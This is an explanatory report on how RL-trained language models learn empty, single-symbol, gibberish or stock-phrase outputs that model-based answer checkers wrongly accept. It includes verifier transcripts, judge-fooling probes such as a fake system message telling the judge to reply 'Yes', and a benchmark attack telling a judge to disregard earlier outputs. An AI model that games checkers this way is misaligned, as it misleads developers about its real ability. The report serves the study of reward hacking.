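# Single-symbol and gibberish exploits of model-based answer checkers

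## How answer checkers turn a model's output into a reward

Single-symbol and gibberish exploits are outputs that contain no answer but still earn a language model full reward during training, because an automatic checker accepts them as correct. The output may be a lone brace or a long string of meaningless text. These exploits occur in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a late stage of training that developers use mainly to improve a model's reasoning. Developers collect questions with known answers and have the model attempt each one several times. The checker compares each attempt with the stored answer, and training then makes accepted attempts more likely and rejected ones less likely.

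Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, trace the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the method popular. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe RLVR as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning from language models. RLVR is attractive largely because the reward takes little computation and needs no human annotators. Researchers also widely assumed that a model would find the reward hard to game.

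### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Each training step starts with a question, q, from a training set that also contains its reference answer, a*. This section uses an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Two acute angles α and β satisfy sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, and the policy has to find β. The reference answer is π/4.

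The policy writes several attempts at this question. It picks each word partly at random, so the attempts differ, and some are wrong. Huang and colleagues sampled eight outputs for each of 1,024 questions per step, which required 8,192 verdicts. One of their runs lasted 700 steps. At that rate, the run needs more than five million verdicts, so the checker has to use little compute for each one.

Most of an output is reasoning, which the checker usually doesn't need. In mathematics, the policy learns to put its final answer inside a marked box, and a small program extracts the contents. *ReDiPPO* (2026), a study of training methods for mathematical reasoning, uses a typical version in which the program takes the last box in the output and compares its contents with a reference answer that is always a whole number. An output without a gradable answer normally scores 0, as it does in *Population-Based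 Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026). Other developers skip extraction and pass the whole output to the checker.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the checker as a function

J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO}

where o is the policy's output. YES becomes a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. The function has the reference answer as one of its inputs, so the checker never has to solve the problem. It only has to decide whether two answers are the same. Some checkers even do without q and compare the two answers alone.

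The last part of the step updates the model. Huang and colleagues did this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 made standard. GRPO compares each output only with the other outputs for the same question. It calculates an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

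Suppose three of eight attempts at the angle question end in π/4, one ends in 45°, and four end in wrong values. If the checker accepts only the three that match the reference literally, the average reward is 0.375. Each of those three gets an advantage of about +1.29, and each of the other five gets about −0.77. Because 45° is the same angle as π/4, the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the checker accepted all four correct attempts, each would get an advantage of +1 and each wrong attempt −1. When all eight attempts receive the same reward, whether 1 or 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

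Only verdicts enter this arithmetic. Whether an answer is true matters to the update exactly as far as the checker gets it right.

### Measuring a checker's errors

A wrong rejection like the one above is a false negative, and a wrong acceptance is a false positive. Three ratios describe how often a checker makes each kind of error. They are defined here using a table of invented counts for 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are correct.

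| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Wrong or empty outputs | 30 | 570 | 600 |

Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct (360 of 390, or 92%). Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts (360 of 400, or 90%). The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty outputs that the checker accepts (30 of 600, or 5%).

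Precision and the false positive rate both concern wrong acceptances, but precision also depends on how many of the outputs are correct. If the policy deteriorated and produced 1,000 outputs, all of them wrong, a checker with the same 5% false positive rate would accept 50 of them and its precision would be zero. The false positive rate, in turn, averages over whatever wrong outputs the tester collected, so the table doesn't show whether the 30 wrong acceptances are unrelated slips or 30 copies of one phrase that the checker accepts every time.

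### Why hand-written rules reject correct answers

The first checkers in RLVR were rule-based verifiers, programs that use hand-written rules to check whether answers match or are equivalent. The simplest compare strings of characters. Better ones parse mathematical notation and can determine that 1/2 and 0.5 are equal.

Huang and colleagues tested three commonly used verifiers. The one in VERL, a training framework, relies mostly on string matching, while those from the Qwen team and Hugging Face interpret LaTeX, the notation models use for formulas. The researchers drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematical training sets, collected answers from several models, and treated the judgements of GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, as correct. Two human annotators checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels and agreed with nearly all of them. The researchers also tested the verifiers on WebInstruct-Verified,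 which includes subjects such as physics and finance. The table gives each verifier's recall on answers from one strong reasoning model, for two of the mathematical sets and for WebInstruct-Verified.

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| HuggingFace | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was 0.98 or higher in all of these tests, so an answer that passes the rules is almost certainly right. But on WebInstruct-Verified, the HuggingFace verifier rejected more than half of the correct answers.

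The rules wrongly rejected 45° in the angle question when the reference answer was π/4. A safe fix is hard to find, because the two expressions are equal only when the question asks for an angle, and a program that treated 45 and π/4 as interchangeable everywhere would accept wrong answers to other questions. In another case, the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4" and the policy had written out the equivalent product, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. Somebody could write a rule for that case, but there would always be other equivalent forms that the rules didn't cover.

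Rule-based checkers miss a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves. Huang and colleagues found lower recall on answers from strong reasoning models than on those from weaker models, because the strong ones solve harder questions, whose answers tend to be long or unusual in form. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. They cite another in which four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of exact rewrites of the reference answer. A recall figure therefore applies only to the program and settings that were tested.

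The lowest figure comes from *StudyBench* (2026), a test of olympiad-level problem solving. Its rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers, and a language model then judged 1,753 of the 5,981 rejected answers equivalent to the reference. That puts the recall of the rules below 30%. The calculation assumes the language model's judgments are correct, so any answer it wrongly accepted makes the rules look worse than they are.

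### Checkers that are themselves language models

A language model can handle cases that the rules cannot, because it can use the question as context. Huang and colleagues show a small reasoning model checking the same pair of answers. It identifies that one is in degrees and the other in radians, converts, and accepts. Zhao and colleagues add that model-based checkers make RLVR possible for many questions with open-ended or unstructured answers, for which nobody can write adequate rules.

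Model-based checkers come in two kinds. A generative verifier is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some paragraphs of reasoning. It may be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a model trained further on examples of right and wrong verdicts. A discriminative verifier, as Huang and colleagues use the term, is a model trained to give its verdict directly, without reasoning text. Their example, xVerify, is also a language model and also writes its verdict as a word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", so the practical difference is that it has been trained to do without the reasoning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of several model-based checkers, limits replies to 16 tokens (words or fragments of words) for a small version of xVerify and 2,048 for one of the reasoning checkers.

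Both kinds of checker do well on ordinary answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested six model-based checkers on 1,000 of a policy's responses, half right and half wrong, and reports accuracies between 93.3% and 98.8%.

Developers can combine rules and a model in a hybrid verifier, which runs the rules first. If the rules accept an output, the reward is 1. If they reject it, the model checks the output and its verdict determines the reward. This keeps the rules' reliable acceptances, which take little compute, and recovers some of their false negatives.

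Huang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the HuggingFace rules alone and with a hybrid that added a general-purpose reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks reached 55.0% with the rules and 57.3% with the hybrid, though training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. On WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules miss more correct answers, training with a hybrid raised the score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 3.6 points.

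A hybrid checker rewards an output if either the rules or the model accepts it, so adding the model can only add acceptances, and some of those will be wrong. On Skywork-OR1, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised recall from 0.877 to 0.903 but lowered precision from 0.988 to 0.954, which means the share of accepted outputs that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%. When the rules correctly reject an output, the model alone decides whether it earns the reward, and empty answers can fool model-based checkers.

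### Use in training, and reward hacking

Nobody seems to have counted how many training runs rely on a model-based checker, but work from 2026 suggests where they have become normal. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, a project led from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained models to derive objects such as matrices, equations and piecewise functions. They found the HuggingFace rules "surprisingly fragile" on such answers and made a strong model-based verifier a central part of the training recipe. In 168 cases where the rules disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, human labels matched o3's verdict 94% of the time. (The sample contains only disagreements, so this figure does not estimate o3's overall accuracy.) DeepSeek reports using a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4, according to *A Survey on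 Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which also notes that laboratories often document these practices only in part.

The use of language models as graders has spread beyond answer checking. Plesner and colleagues, in experiments on medical, legal and financial questions, used a language model to mark each response against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The model gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion, and these verdicts add up to the reward. Because the model has no single reference answer to compare with, the reward depends even more heavily on its judgement.

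Some papers still compute the training reward with rules. *ReDiPPO* and *StudyBench* use a language model only when they evaluate a finished policy, to recheck answers that the rules rejected. *StudyBench* keeps the model out of the training reward because its rules have high precision. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses rules alone for both training and evaluation on the single-turn tasks it takes from an NVIDIA training set, which include mathematics and programming. The choice of checker seems to depend on the form of the answers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses a symbolic checker for mathematics, test cases for programs, and an 8-billion-parameter language model that replies YES or NO for trivia, science and medical questions.

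With any checker, the policy learns from verdicts that are only a proxy for what the developers want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In RLVR, this happens when a policy learns to produce more outputs that the checker accepts but not more correct answers.

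## What a single-symbol or gibberish exploit is

Huang and colleagues found a policy doing this in one of their training runs and published two of the checker's transcripts. The checker, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was a small reasoning model they had fine-tuned to compare answers. Its prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the policy's extracted answer, with instructions to compare the two answers step by step and end with 1 if they were equivalent and 0 if they weren't.

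In one transcript, the question is the sum 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30 and the reference answer is 0.3. The policy's answer is a single opening brace, "{". The verifier's output first describes this answer as a set whose only element is 0.3. It then treats a set with one element as equivalent to that element, using {5} and 5 as a parallel case. After a brief check for exceptions, the verifier returns 1. But the policy never wrote 0.3, which appears only in the reference answer. The claim about sets is also wrong, since {0.3} and 0.3 are different objects in standard mathematics.

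The other transcript has a much harder question. A function f on the real numbers satisfies f(x²) + f(y²) = f(x + y)² − 2xy for all x and y, and the policy has to find how many values the sum f(−2019) + … + f(2019) can take. The reference answer is 2039191. The policy's answer is several lines of random letters, digits and punctuation. The verifier's reasoning is half a sentence that begins to restate the task, copies out the random string and stops. Unlike its reasoning about the brace, it contains no argument, but the verifier still labels the two answers mathematically equivalent and returns 1.

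Most of the exploits Huang and colleagues found against this checker followed one of these two patterns, which they named "single symbol" and "gibberish".

### Definition

An output is a single-symbol or gibberish exploit if it consists of a lone character or meaningless text and meets three conditions:

1. It contains no candidate answer to the question.
2. The checker accepts it.
3. The policy came to produce it because the checker had rewarded outputs like it.

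The last condition requires only that training make accepted outputs more likely. The policy doesn't have to know that a checker exists or intend anything. The condition applies to a habit, not to a single output. The first brace in a training run may be an accident, such as an answer that broke off after one character. Writing braces becomes an exploit when the reward for that first one leads the policy to write more.

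Researchers often test a checker with strings they wrote themselves. This report calls such a string a probe. It may contain no answer and still be accepted, but no policy learned to produce it. An exploit can also be used as a probe. The brace, an exploit in the training run above, became a probe when Huang and colleagues included it in a set of test strings for 16 checkers. Of the 13 types of string in that set, only empty symbols and gibberish had appeared in training, and the researchers devised the other eleven.

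A successful probe shows that a checker has a weakness, but a policy may never learn to exploit it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned to make their checker, accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols in these tests. When they trained a policy with that model as the checker, they saw no reward hacking.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* separates the two questions by also measuring how often a policy produces a given family of strings on its own. For two of the families, the highest rate on hard questions was 4.4%. Under one of the judges, that rate would have produced fewer than 0.17 rewarded responses per training step, so the researchers did not train against that judge. The study also uses strings that researchers seed into training. A seeded string meets all three conditions if the checker's rewards then make it more common, even though the policy didn't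 discover it.

Probes found by automated search can exaggerate the danger further. Gupta and Joshi describe an attack that searches a judge's own output distribution for tokens it will accept. These tokens pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which the survey treats as an upper bound. More realistic tokens, appended to a response, produced rates of 27.5% to 58% on judges based on Llama models and at most 23% on those based on Qwen and Gemma.

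Zhao and colleagues use the term "master key" for a string that a checker accepts across many questions. The term covers both exploits and probes. Of the ten master keys they tested, three were English reasoning openers like those a policy had produced in training. The researchers added the other seven: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

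### Hard cases

It isn't always obvious whether an output contains a candidate answer. A practical test is to imagine a reader who sees the question and the output but not the reference answer. If this reader can point to something in the output as the proposed answer, right or wrong, the output contains a candidate.

The "{" in the first transcript is an empty answer, even though the verifier treated it as the start of {0.3}. The imagined reader couldn't tell what was going to follow the brace. The number came from the reference answer in the verifier's prompt, and the verifier could have completed the same brace to match any other reference. An output of "{0.3" would be different, because the policy would have supplied the number and left out only the closing brace.

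Whether a single-symbol answer is an exploit also depends on the question. If a question asks which character opens a block of code in the programming language C, a lone opening brace is the correct answer.

A blank space contains no candidate answer to any ordinary question, but some checkers accept it. General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, accepted a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the questions in the MATH test set used by Zhao and colleagues. The researchers chose the blank themselves as a probe.

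Whether a blank could become an exploit depends partly on the program that runs before the checker. If that program gives a score of 0 to every output without a boxed answer, a blank never reaches the checker. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* instead sends the checker the last non-empty box, or the last 1,000 characters of the response if there is no box, so an unboxed response of up to 1,000 characters reaches the checker unchanged.

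"Thought process:" is a readable phrase, not a single symbol or gibberish, but it contains no answer. Zhao and colleagues first saw such openers in a collapsed training run that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large general-purpose model, as the judge. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge was rewarding them. In that run, the openers met all three conditions, so they are the same kind of exploit in a different form.

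When the researchers later gave "Thought process:" to other judges, it was a probe. The prompt for the general-purpose judges in those tests told them to compare only the final answers, and to reply NO if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A judge that accepted the phrase was thus going against its instructions. (The prompt in the two transcripts from Huang and colleagues was less strict. Their shorter prompt, which leaves out the question, tells the checker to reject nonsensical answers such as a random string, but the longer version used with the fine-tuned checker does not.)

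**A long output that contains the right answer.** Suppose a policy writes two pages of confused text and then the right answer, "so β is 45°". The imagined reader can find the proposed answer, and a checker that accepts it is correct, however bad the two pages are.

Random text is harder to classify, because it can contain the right characters by chance. Huang and colleagues used random strings of 1,000 characters as gibberish probes. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 95 printable ones, such a string will almost certainly contain a "3". It has about a 0.1% chance of containing "0.3", and practically no chance of containing "2039191". A stray "3" is not a candidate answer, because a reader who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to choose it over the other 999 characters.

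The test also has to cover the policy's whole output, not just the part the checker receives, because a faulty extraction program can reduce a good answer to a stray symbol. If the checker then accepts the symbol, the reward is still correct and the fault lies in the extraction. Huang and colleagues report that in their run the policy itself produced the single character.

### Similar behaviour that falls outside the definition

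The wrong answers that checkers most often accept are plausible ones. Huang and colleagues tested checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers to mathematical problems, using only answers that the rules had not accepted. The checker in the transcripts had an average precision of 0.73 on this difficult subset, so about 27% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These wrong answers were attempts to solve the problem, which require a policy to work on each question, whereas an empty answer requires no work and can be reused on the next question.

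Training also affects the two errors differently. Fine-tuning raised the checker's precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it also raised its acceptance of empty symbols from 23.6% to 29.5%. Its acceptance of gibberish fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. A developer who measured only precision on ordinary answers would have missed the increased acceptance of empty symbols.

Other outputs assert their own correctness or give the judge instructions. Huang and colleagues wrote examples as probes for their test set, including a statement that the answer is correct because the writer has verified it, and a fake system message instructing the judge to reply "Yes". These strings also contain no candidate answer, and checkers sometimes accept them, but unlike a brace, they contain a claim or instruction that could influence the judge. A policy that learned to produce one through reward would be exploiting the checker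 with an empty answer, but its output would be neither a single symbol nor gibberish. Developers could also find it more easily by searching the outputs for claims about correctness.

Some policies exploit a checker with outputs that are accurate but miss the purpose of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) described eastbound and westbound trains to models and asked for a rule that explained the difference. In a simple case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead wrote that train 0 is eastbound and train 1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the answer gives each train the right direction accepts this list. GPT-5 also produced a disguised version of such a list, which had the form of a rule but referred to individual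 cars by name.

To detect such lists, the researchers changed only the names of the trains and cars. A real rule about red cars still works after this change, but a list of names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original task and failed on the renamed one. Over 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took four shortcuts and the smaller GPT-5 Nano took 368. GPT-5 Mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder tasks.

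Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to RLVR because none of the models they classed as trained without it took shortcuts. This comparison is weaker than it looks because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three OLMo models in the study, which are known to have had RLVR training, took no shortcuts either.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with a verifier that checked only the directions and the other with a verifier that also renamed the objects. In the first run, the rewards from the two kinds of check began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. So a verifier that checks too little can cause a policy to learn this shortcut, at least for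 a model of that size on this one kind of logic task.

The lists satisfy the condition about learning from reward, but they aren't empty answers, because each one contains specific, correct claims about the trains. The policy also has to write a new list for every task. The verifier checks the directions correctly, but the developers' mistake was to check only the directions when they wanted a rule. With the brace, the checker had the right criterion, equivalence to 0.3, but applied it wrongly.

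Meaningless text counts as a gibberish exploit only when it takes the place of the answer. A policy may reason in mixed languages or in fragments that no person can follow, and then put π/4 in the box. Developers may have other reasons to dislike this, but it does not exploit the checker, which still has a real answer to compare and can judge it correctly.

### Earlier examples of confident verdicts on meaningless inputs

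Long before RLVR, researchers had seen machine-learning models produce high-confidence outputs for meaningless inputs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random images, repeatedly altered them at random, and kept the versions that an image classifier assigned to a category with the highest confidence. With a classifier of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

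A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool when the search altered pixels one by one than when it favoured regular patterns. Median confidence across the classifier's 1,000 categories reached 21.59% after 20,000 rounds of the pixel search and 88.11% after 5,000 rounds of the pattern search. Many images from the pattern search contained some feature of the category, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background, without showing the object.

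This is the closest of the older results to an exploit, because the images came from a search that kept whatever scored well. The researchers had hoped the search would produce recognizable pictures. They also tried retraining the classifiers with the fooling images labelled as a separate category. After 15 rounds of retraining on the digits, the search still found new images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. For the photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%.

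Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, produced meaningless text by shortening real questions. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to a model's prediction, as long as the prediction stayed the same. In one example, the model was given a paragraph and asked what Tesla had spent Astor's money on, and it correctly picked out his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

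The shortened reading-comprehension questions in that study averaged 2.27 words. People had an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, of 31.72 on them, compared with 80.58 on the originals. The model could still answer because the paragraph was in its input, much as the verifier's prompt still contained 0.3 when the policy had written only a brace. But the researchers shortened the questions themselves, so the results correspond to probes.

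The most recent of these precursors involved language models as judges. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built "null models", programs that give the same fixed response to every instruction, and entered them in automatic tests of chatbot quality. In AlpacaEval 2.0, one of these tests, GPT-4 compares each response with one from a reference model. Simple appeals to the judge failed; for example, a null model that always replied "Pick me!" won less than 1% of its comparisons.

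A response that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt did far better, with a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length. It contained an instruction to disregard the outputs above it, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty outputs. The judge apparently treated this as the real comparison. The researchers then used a random search to find a prefix of mostly meaningless fragments, which raised the win rate to 86.5%. The best verified score by a real model at the time was 57.5%.

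Zheng and colleagues designed the winning response as a probe to confuse the judge, and it relied on instructions as well as noise. Unlike an answer checker in RLVR, the judge had to choose the better of two responses and had no correct answer to compare them with.

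## Training runs in which policies found these exploits

The brace and the random string in the two transcripts come from a training run that looked healthy for about 450 steps. Huang and colleagues then trained the same policy with the same checker on two other sets of questions, and the reward became unreliable both times. Other researchers have described policies that learned to earn reward with a stock phrase, a block of useless code or a birthday greeting. These accounts vary widely in detail and in how well they fit the definition of a single-symbol or gibberish exploit.

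### One verifier exploited on three sets of questions

Huang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024. The base version has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The first run used questions from DeepscaleR, a collection of math problems common in this kind of research. An attempt could be up to 8,192 tokens long, and each run took about three days on 32 GPUs.

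Huang and colleagues trained their policy without a KL penalty, setting its coefficient to 0. Many training recipes subtract this penalty from the reward when the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as, as measured by the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues' algorithm limited how far a single update could move the policy, but no penalty kept it near its starting point over hundreds of updates.

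The checker was a hybrid of the HuggingFace rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to get higher recall and more concise verdicts. They took 1,000 questions from DeepscaleR and had a strong reasoning model write eight answers to each. GPT-4o labelled each answer as matching the reference or not. The untuned model then judged each answer eight times, for up to 64,000 judgements. The researchers discarded duplicates and judgements that disagreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining 20,000 or so.

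This method, rejection fine-tuning, trains a model on its own outputs after the bad ones are filtered out. It worked on ordinary answers, raising the verifier's average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on the difficult subset that the rules had not accepted. But the training answers all came from a strong model that was trying to solve the problems, so they probably included few or no empty answers.

For about 450 steps, the training reward from the hybrid checker stayed close to the oracle reward, which in this study came from GPT-4o. By then the policy had received about 3.7 million verdicts, at 8,192 outputs per step. The training reward then surged while the oracle reward did not. Toward the end of the run, the oracle reward fell steeply, accuracy on the test benchmarks dropped, and training collapsed.

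The run's best average score on the six mathematical benchmarks was 55.6, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone and 57.3 for the hybrid with the untuned base model. Most of the benefit of adding a model to the rules had therefore disappeared, even though these figures come from the best saved version of each policy and so leave out the damage at the end of the exploited run. The remaining gain of 0.6 points may not be real, since the policy beat the rules-trained one on three of the six benchmarks and lost on the other three.

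Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Skywork-OR1's math questions and on the broader WebInstruct-Verified dataset. The table compares the exploited runs with runs that used only the rules and with runs that added General-Verifier, a checker from another research team. The first two rows show average scores over the six math benchmarks, and the last row shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

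| Training questions | Step at which the rewards diverged | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and General-Verifier | Rules and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | about 450 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 400 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | about 200 | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The repeat runs did more harm than the first run. On Skywork-OR1, even the best saved version of the policy scored 3.2 points below the policy trained with rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, the gap between the training reward and the oracle reward grew to about 0.2 (full reward is 1), and the policy scored slightly lower after training than before.

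The rewards also diverged earlier on the sets where the rules have lower recall (0.88 and 0.47, against 0.94 on DeepscaleR). Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, and the sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

There is less direct evidence of what the policy wrote in the WebInstruct-Verified run. Huang and colleagues infer reward hacking from the gap between the two rewards and from the falling test score. Both transcripts they published concern math questions, so readers cannot tell whether the policy answered physics or finance questions with braces, gibberish or something else.

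### Checkers that the same policy did not exploit

The study includes eight runs with a model as part of the checker. The three that show reward hacking all used R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B. The other five either tracked the oracle reward or showed no sign of hacking. Three of these used General-Verifier, one on each set of questions. The other two were on DeepscaleR, one with the untuned base model and one with the discriminative verifier xVerify. The runs that used only rules showed no sign of hacking on any of the three sets.

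Fine-tuning may not fully explain why the fine-tuned verifier was exploited and the untuned one was not. Huang and colleagues stress that fine-tuning made the verifier more fragile, but the two runs probably also used different prompts. In the researchers' tests, the prompt for fine-tuned verifiers included the question, while the prompt for untuned models left it out and told them to reject nonsensical answers. If training used the same prompts, the untuned verifier was told to reject the kind of output that the policy learned to produce in the other run.

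The policy never exploited General-Verifier, a fine-tuned model whose prompt includes the question and which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Yet General-Verifier accepted 18.1% of the gibberish probes, compared with 10.6% for the verifier that the policy did exploit. Neither fine-tuning nor including the question is enough to explain which runs produced exploits, and a checker's acceptance rate on gibberish probes doesn't predict it either.

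Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the weaknesses that the probes had revealed in the untuned model, but they did not test this. The explanation is also incomplete, because the same policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier with strings as simple as a brace, which the untuned model accepted nearly as often. Chance may have contributed, since a policy has to write an empty answer that the checker accepts before training can reinforce it, and the study reports only one run for each combination of checker and questions.

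The length of the run also matters. If the researchers had stopped the DeepscaleR run at step 400, the fine-tuned verifier would have looked as safe as the others, and the paper might have recommended it. The other runs therefore show only that this policy did not hack the reward before training ended. For xVerify, the published comparison of the two rewards ends at step 550, about 100 steps after the fine-tuned verifier had failed on the same questions.

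### A collapse under a much larger judge

The collapsed run in which Zhao and colleagues first saw reasoning openers also started from Qwen2.5-7B and used 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a dataset gathered from the web. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times the size of the policy and had not been fine-tuned as a checker. It supplied the reward with no rule-based check before it.

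The researchers used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO, and normalized the rewards to keep training stable. The policy went through the questions once, making four attempts at each, with at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. It produced about 120,000 outputs in total, roughly a thirtieth of what Huang and colleagues' policy had produced on DeepscaleR before its rewards diverged.

As the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Response length and KL divergence were both very different in a comparison run that didn't collapse. Unlike Huang and colleagues, these researchers penalized the policy for drifting from the starting model, but the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, was evidently too weak to outweigh the reward for empty answers.

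After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 new questions from the same source. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar phrases, such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:", bring the total to over 99%. The outputs had almost nothing to do with the questions. The only phrase in the published list that hints at a question's content is "Let's solve the equation step by step.", which accounts for about seven outputs.

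The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that a 7-billion-parameter model had learned to answer that many of the questions.

This run shows that the exploits don't require a fine-tuned or small checker like the one in the DeepscaleR run. Zhao and colleagues used a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, without further fine-tuning, and it failed faster and more completely than Huang and colleagues' verifier.

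The same judge had seemed one of the safest in Huang and colleagues' tests, where it accepted 0.4% of the empty symbols, none of the gibberish and 1.2% of all the probes on average. But none of their 13 types of probe was a bare reasoning opener, and their prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question. Zhao and colleagues used a prompt that included the question, and the judge accepted "Thought process:" for 67.0% to 90.9% of the questions, depending on the test set. Huang and colleagues' results would not have warned a developer choosing this judge about the phrase that the policy later found.

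Both studies used one small policy from 2024, which is far weaker than the models that laboratories train in 2026. They show that a weak policy can find these exploits without help, but they don't estimate how often a stronger one would. Huang and colleagues expect stronger policies to exploit more of a checker's weaknesses. However, a policy that can solve most of its training questions has less to gain from an empty answer.

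### Useless code in an agent's messages

One case comes from training an agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating software. In *Gaia2*, a project at Meta, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, such as email, calendar and contacts, and wrote tasks for an agent to complete on it. In one task, the user asks which city most of their friends live in. The agent has to look through the contacts and chats and then send the user the answer.

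The checker in this environment, the ARE Verifier, examines only the agent's write actions, which are the ones that change something or send a message. Human annotators have recorded the write actions that each task needs. The verifier first confirms that the agent used the right tools the right number of times, then tries to match each recorded action with one of the agent's. It requires an exact match for details such as the ID of the email the agent replies to. For details that can vary, such as the wording of a message, a language model receives the user's task, the agent's version and the recorded version, and decides whether the two versions are equivalent.

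Most tasks need several actions, so an agent has to pass several checks. The Search tasks need only one write action, the final message with the answer. For these tasks, the language model does almost exactly what an answer checker does in RLVR.

The exploit appeared in these Search tasks when Froger and colleagues used the verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. The agent learned to put strings resembling computer code into its messages, which became more complex as training went on. The researchers say these strings "overwhelmed" the judge, but they report no test of this explanation.

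In the published example, the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most events. The judge accepted a message in which the agent wrote that it could now count the events, followed by "Here's what I found" and a heading for the most common contact. Instead of a name, the agent then gave jumbled template code with nested conditions and counters, followed by the same closing tag repeated many times.

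The message contains no candidate answer, because a reader who saw it and the question without the reference couldn't identify any contact as its answer. The code could be read as a procedure for finding the contact, which is arguably a kind of answer, but the user had asked for a name and no program was going to run the code. The judge accepted the message, and the agent learned to write such messages because they earned reward, so all three conditions hold.

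It is harder to say whether the text is meaningless enough to count as gibberish. Unlike random characters, this code has structure, with conditions that refer to events and attendees, and it follows a readable introduction much like the openers in Zhao and colleagues' run. It seems best to treat it as a partly disguised gibberish exploit. The disguise could matter in practice, because a filter for random characters or very short outputs would probably let the message through.

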